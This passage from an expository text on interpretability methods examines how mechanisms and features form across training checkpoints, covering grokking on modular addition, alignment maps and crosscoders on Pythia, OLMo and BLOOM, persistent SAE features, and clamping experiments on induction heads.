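Both measures changed steadily before test accuracy jumped, so Nanda and colleagues divide training into three phases. The network memorises the training pairs, then develops the rotation mechanism, and finally loses the memorised answers because of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Test accuracy jumps in this final phase. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the jump as the point when the general algorithm can compete with the memorised one, whose "noise" had been hampering it.

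This history is more convincing than the DAS maps because Nanda and colleagues fitted nothing at the earlier checkpoints. They took the frequencies from the finished network and checked how well the earlier checkpoints performed with those frequencies alone. They also found that grokking does not occur without regularisation, which fits their account of the final phase. But this test does not isolate that phase, because weight decay acts on every weight and could also affect how the rotation mechanism forms.

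The restricted loss is only as accurate as the explanation it is based on. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) applied it to modular subtraction and found that the restricted loss was much higher than the ordinary loss, because the network also depended on frequencies outside the key set. A researcher who followed this measure through training would underestimate how much the network had learned. The measure would also miss any early mechanism that used other frequencies and later disappeared.

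### Indirect objects: simpler maps become enough

Nobody has an equally complete explanation of a language model, so most researchers have to fit a map from its activations to their hypothesis. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues extended their indirect-object experiment to checkpoints of Pythia-410M. The variable in this experiment records which name is repeated. They fitted new maps to the middle layer at each checkpoint and measured IIA.

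| Map | IIA during training |
|---|---|
| Nonlinear, 8 layers | Nearly perfect at every checkpoint, including step 0 |
| Nonlinear, 4 layers | Similar, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Nonlinear, 1 or 2 layers | Becomes perfect later in training |
| Rotation | Broadly follows the model's accuracy and is nearly perfect only at the end |

The model started to learn the task only around step 3,000, so the largest map gives no information about when the mechanism formed, as expected from the theorem on unrestricted maps. The results for smaller maps suggest that training makes the variable easier to extract, but they don't show that the model has started to use it. Sutter and colleagues think the dip at step 1,000 may come from the model relying on overall word frequencies and mostly ignoring context. If so, the curve partly reflects how much information about the sentence is available to the map.

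The rotation's history looks the most believable, and Sutter and colleagues say it inclines them to think the model represents the variable linearly. But they can't justify this formally, and they note that the rotation's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so the rotation may be learning part of the task too.

Some further support for rotations came from small networks trained to follow one of two algorithms for a logic task. In the second layer, rotations matched the algorithm the network was trained to follow almost perfectly and the other algorithm only about 65% to 75% of the time, while nonlinear maps matched both almost perfectly. However, the training had assigned each variable to particular neurons, so it had created the kind of encoding that rotations can find.

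New names showed a clearer difference between the untrained and fully trained versions of Pythia-410M. The maps failed on these names in the untrained model, but in the trained model a nonlinear map worked perfectly and a rotation did reasonably well. Sutter and colleagues ran this test only at the start and end of training. Repeating it at every checkpoint would give a much more useful history than the results on familiar names.

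The researchers also repeated the original test on five models trained with different random seeds. One model never learned the task. Another learned it, but they couldn't find a good map for it, even a nonlinear one. They attribute this mainly to poor training of the map.

A sudden rise in IIA between two checkpoints could mean only that the later checkpoint made the map slightly easier to train, because a map's loss can drop suddenly during its own training. When the researchers fitted a map to an untrained Pythia-31M, the map's loss stayed flat from about step 4,000 to step 6,000 of its training and then dropped suddenly. Someone who stopped at step 5,000 would have concluded that the network didn't match the algorithm, while someone who stopped at step 7,000 might have concluded that it did.

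A fall in IIA can be misleading too. On the logic task, the rotation's score for one algorithm rose early in training and later fell in the last two layers, while the scores for nonlinear maps stayed nearly perfect. Sutter and colleagues hypothesise that the network kept the algorithm but switched to a nonlinear encoding.

### Crosscoders: when a feature matters

Each checkpoint's SAE has its own list of features, so feature 500 in one SAE has no connection with feature 500 in the next checkpoint's SAE. A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning one list for several checkpoints together. It computes each feature's value by adding up contributions from all the checkpoints' activations, then uses separate weights to reconstruct each checkpoint's activation.

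Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained crosscoders on the middle layers of three language models with about a billion parameters each: Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM. Their tests were mostly about subject-verb agreement. To find when a feature matters, they estimated how setting it to zero would change the log-probability of the wrong verb minus that of the right one. Their score, RELIE (relative indirect effect), is each checkpoint's share of the total effect:

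RELIE at a checkpoint = |effect at that checkpoint| / sum of |effects| at all the checkpoints

If a feature has effects of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 at three checkpoints, its RELIE scores are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The table gives four features from Pythia-1B and names each checkpoint by the number of tokens the model had been trained on.

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
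| The word piece "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Pythia's accuracy on agreement rose from about 50% at 128 million tokens to over 90% at 4 billion (about step 2,000) and then stayed fairly level, but the features continued to change. Many important features responded to particular word pieces early on, while later ones more often responded to grammatical classes. The checkpoints at 4 billion and 286 billion tokens shared many important features, but each also had many of its own.

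The multilingual model BLOOM showed a similar change. Its accuracy was about the same after 55 billion and 341 billion tokens, but by the later checkpoint its languages shared more of their important features, especially languages written in the Latin script. A model can therefore change how it does a task without getting better at it.

RELIE has limitations as evidence of this. It ignores sign, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and hurts equally at another looks equally important at both. It also ignores overall size, although Bayazit and colleagues reduce this problem by looking only at features with large effects. They estimate the effects with integrated gradients and acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a causal relationship. The results also depend on the choice of checkpoints, and they chose ones where accuracy or activations had changed.

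The crosscoder computes each feature's value from all the checkpoints, so the value used to reconstruct an early activation may depend partly on the finished model. A feature could then seem to exist early because the later model has it. One could test this by computing the feature's value from the early checkpoint alone and checking whether the effect remains.

### Life histories: which features last

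Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, instead trained separate SAEs on seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, then matched features that were active on similar tokens. They called a feature a "persistent carrier" if they could follow it through at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. They found 51 in the smaller model and 49 in the larger one.

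To test whether the carriers matter, they removed all of them at once from the finished model and measured how much its loss rose. For comparison, they removed about as many features of two other kinds. They had arranged the features in a hierarchy, in which one feature ranks above another if it is active on most of the tokens that activate the other and on many more. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

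| Features removed | Rise in loss, 160M | Rise in loss, 410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent carriers | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Features high in the hierarchy that did not persist | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Features at the bottom of the hierarchy | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

In the larger model, the carriers clearly matter more than the other features. In the smaller one, the intervals for the first two groups overlap considerably, and almost all of the effect comes from 19 carriers that are hard to interpret, many of which respond to fragments of characters. Removing these 19 raised the loss by 0.91, compared with only 0.001 for the 32 carriers with clearer meanings.

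Stecher and colleagues also argue that the carriers form early, since 73% of them were present by step 1,000 in the smaller model and 59% in the larger one. But this is partly true by definition, because a feature that first appears at step 80,000 can be present at only three of the six checkpoints, too few to qualify as a carrier. They also report that every carrier was present by step 1,000 when carriers had to be present at all six checkpoints, but that requirement guarantees the result.

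Some carriers seem to predate training. In the smaller model, 35% of them (39% in one of the paper's tables) were already weakly active at step 0. The researchers conclude that early training partly amplifies structure in the random weights. This may be right, but as in the experiments on hidden Markov models, matching patterns of activity in an untrained network are not enough to show that a mechanism has begun to form.

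Activity at step 1,000 partly predicted which features would become carriers. A future carrier ranked above another feature about 80% of the time. In the smaller model, only 4 of the 37 highest-ranked features were carriers, which is about nine times better than chance but too inaccurate to identify carriers individually.

Stecher and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and does not establish how the carriers form. Their claim that the carriers "seed" later features is also correlational, since it rests on overlaps in when features are active. A broad feature will overlap with many narrower ones whether or not it helped them form. To test the claim, researchers would have to suppress the carriers during training and see whether the later features still appeared.

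### Fitting a new direction or keeping the final one

The maps of Pythia-1B used a new direction at each checkpoint. Applying the finished model's direction at every checkpoint would avoid fitting anything to the earlier networks, but it can fail merely because the direction of the encoding changed during training.

Suppose that at step 1,000 a model encodes grammatical number along the direction (1, 0), and the singular and plural activations differ by (4, 0). By the end of training, the encoding has moved to (0.6, 0.8). Swapping along this final direction at step 1,000 changes the activation by only (1.44, 1.92). If the early model uses only the first coordinate, the swap has 36% of its full effect, even though the model already encodes number well. In general, the effect is proportional to the square of the cosine of the angle between the two directions.

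Stecher and colleagues found evidence that encodings move in this way. The carriers were active on much the same tokens from step 1,000 onwards, but their directions kept changing for most of training. When they put the directions from step 1,000 into the finished model, loss rose by 0.96 in the smaller model and 0.61 in the larger one, slightly more than when they removed the carriers completely. They didn't test the final directions on early checkpoints, but these would probably do badly too.

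Newly trained SAEs can fail as well. In the last layer of Pythia-160M, the number of active SAE features fell from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000, while the model's loss continued to improve. Training the SAE on ten times as much data barely changed the count. The researchers attribute the drop to a change in the geometry of the layer's activations, which this kind of SAE can't represent well. The number of active features is therefore a poor measure of how much the layer was still doing.

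The two approaches work best together. If the final direction works at an early checkpoint, fitting at that checkpoint can't explain the result. If only a new direction works, the encoding may have changed or the method may have created the effect, and a control task at the same checkpoint can help distinguish these cases. If neither works but swapping the whole activation does, the information is probably there in a form that the method can't isolate.

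Nanda and colleagues could apply the finished network's frequencies without this problem because a frequency describes how the output depends on the inputs, rather than a direction inside the network. A rotation of the internal encoding during training would not have affected the restricted loss. For most language tasks, nobody knows of an equivalent description.

### Intervening on the training process

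All these studies intervene on saved networks, which can show what a part does at a checkpoint but not whether the next part needed it to develop. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) make this distinction in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* and describe evidence from checkpoints as only correlational. They instead control chosen activations throughout training, which they call clamping, while the rest of the network learns.

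Induction heads let a model continue a pattern it has seen earlier in its input. In the sequence "A 0 B 1 A", the right continuation is 0. An attention head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of 0 also holds information about A. At the final A, the induction head in the second layer attends to the position that holds information about A, and copies the 0 there to the output.

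Singh and colleagues trained a small two-layer transformer on sequences like this, with images in place of the letters. The labels were random in every sequence, so the network had to use the examples in the sequence. Accuracy stayed at about 50% for a while, because the network chose one of the two labels in the sequence but did no better than chance at choosing the right one. Accuracy then rose suddenly to 99.99% as several induction heads formed.

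In the fully trained network, removing any one of the eight second-layer heads barely changed accuracy, except for head 3, whose removal lowered it by about one percentage point. But head 3 could reach 98% accuracy with all the others switched off. Singh and colleagues conclude that the heads' effects add together and that removing heads one at a time can hide what they do.

The researchers then retrained the network eight times from the same starting weights, each time with only one second-layer head active. Every head learned the task almost perfectly by itself, though the jump came later than in the full network. The extra heads therefore speed up learning, but none of them is necessary for another to form.

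The order in which the heads appeared poorly predicted how quickly each could learn alone. Head 1 appeared second in the full network but was the third slowest by itself. Singh and colleagues suggest it may form sooner when head 3 is present. Checkpoints of the full network would show head 1 forming after head 3, but not that head 1 can also form without head 3.

By clamping other activations, they identified three parts of the mechanism that develop smoothly and whose interaction may cause the sudden jump. One part copies the label to the output, which researchers had often assumed was easy to learn. As with modular addition, accuracy can change suddenly without a sudden change in every part of the mechanism.

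These experiments use a tiny network and an artificial task, and the single-head runs all started from the same weights. Clamping also has a weakness similar to that of interventions on finished models. A network that learns around a clamped activation may develop in a way it never would in normal training. If the network can learn the task with one part blocked, that part isn't necessary, but the network may still rely on it when it is available.

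In a large model, each test of this kind needs more training, but not necessarily a full run. For example, researchers could restart Pythia-1B from step 1,000 and prevent later layers from using information about "No" at the word "has". If the model still learned to choose between "any" and "some" by step 2,000, using the information at "has" would not be necessary for that improvement. The test would take less than 1% of the original training.

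### What a history can add to a score

A training history allows four tests that a single score on a finished model does not.

| Prediction | Result that would count against it | Other possible reason for a good result |
|---|---|---|
| The method finds no mechanism before training | A high score in the untrained network | The method finds structure that training creates but the model does not use |
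| The effect is present by the time the model can do the task | The model does the task while the effect is absent | Several unrelated abilities develop at the same time |
| Parts of the mechanism appear in a stated order | A different order | Some parts are easier to detect than others |
| Blocking one part prevents or delays the next | The next part forms on time | The block does general damage |

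A partly trained checkpoint can be a better control than an untrained network because it already has features that a method could use. Pythia-410M at step 2,000 has learned a good deal about English but can't yet identify indirect objects. If a method finds the hypothesised algorithm in that checkpoint, the method may be relying on the model's general knowledge of language, a problem that a test at step 0 can't reveal.

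When a model learns many things at once, a direction and an ability appearing at the same time is weak evidence that they are related. Pythia-1B makes much of its progress on polarity items, filler-gap sentences and subject-verb agreement in the first few thousand steps, so a direction for agreement could seem to appear at the same time as the model's ability to choose "any". Researchers can compare the direction's timing with that of several abilities, but checkpoints 1,000 steps apart may not be close enough to distinguish them.

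Adding training runs would help more than adding sentences, because all the checkpoints from one run are a single sample of how a model can develop. If an ability appeared at step 2,000 in some runs and step 5,000 in others, and the effect appeared with it each time, the match would be much less likely to be a coincidence. A run in which the model never learns the task, like one of the five that Sutter and colleagues tested, is particularly useful because a faithful measure should stay low throughout.

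The timing test also has to allow for a mechanism that forms before the ability, as in modular addition. It is a bigger problem for an explanation if the ability comes first. If a model already gets 90% of a task right when the proposed mechanism has no effect, it must be using something else at that point. The changing features in Pythia and BLOOM suggest that the model could still switch to the proposed mechanism later. A training history can therefore refute a claim about how a model first learned a task without refuting an explanation of the finished model.

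Predictions about the order in which parts of a network develop depend on a theory of learning as well as an explanation of the network. The two parts of an induction circuit could develop together, even though information passes through the first layer before the second, because neither part may be useful without the other. Researchers should therefore state the expected order and their reason for it before they look at the checkpoints, since it is easy to find a reason for almost any order afterwards.

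Blocking one part gives the most direct evidence that another depends on it, but the test needs a control. If blocking one attention head delays the next part by 3,000 steps, and blocking an unrelated head delays it by 2,800, most of the delay is not due to the proposed mechanism. The comparison should also cover several runs, because the timing may vary by hundreds of steps without any intervention.

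CausalGym, RAVEL, MIB, InterpBench, SAEBench and AxBench all score methods on finished networks. CausalGym's maps of Pythia-1B are a case study and don't affect any method's score. Modular addition would be a sensible first task for a benchmark of training histories, because the mechanism is well understood and researchers can train the network many times with little compute. The benchmark could score a method on how closely its estimate of when rotation forms matches the timing indicated by the restricted loss. As with other small test beds, a good score wouldn't guarantee success on a language model, where several mechanisms develop together and may replace one another.
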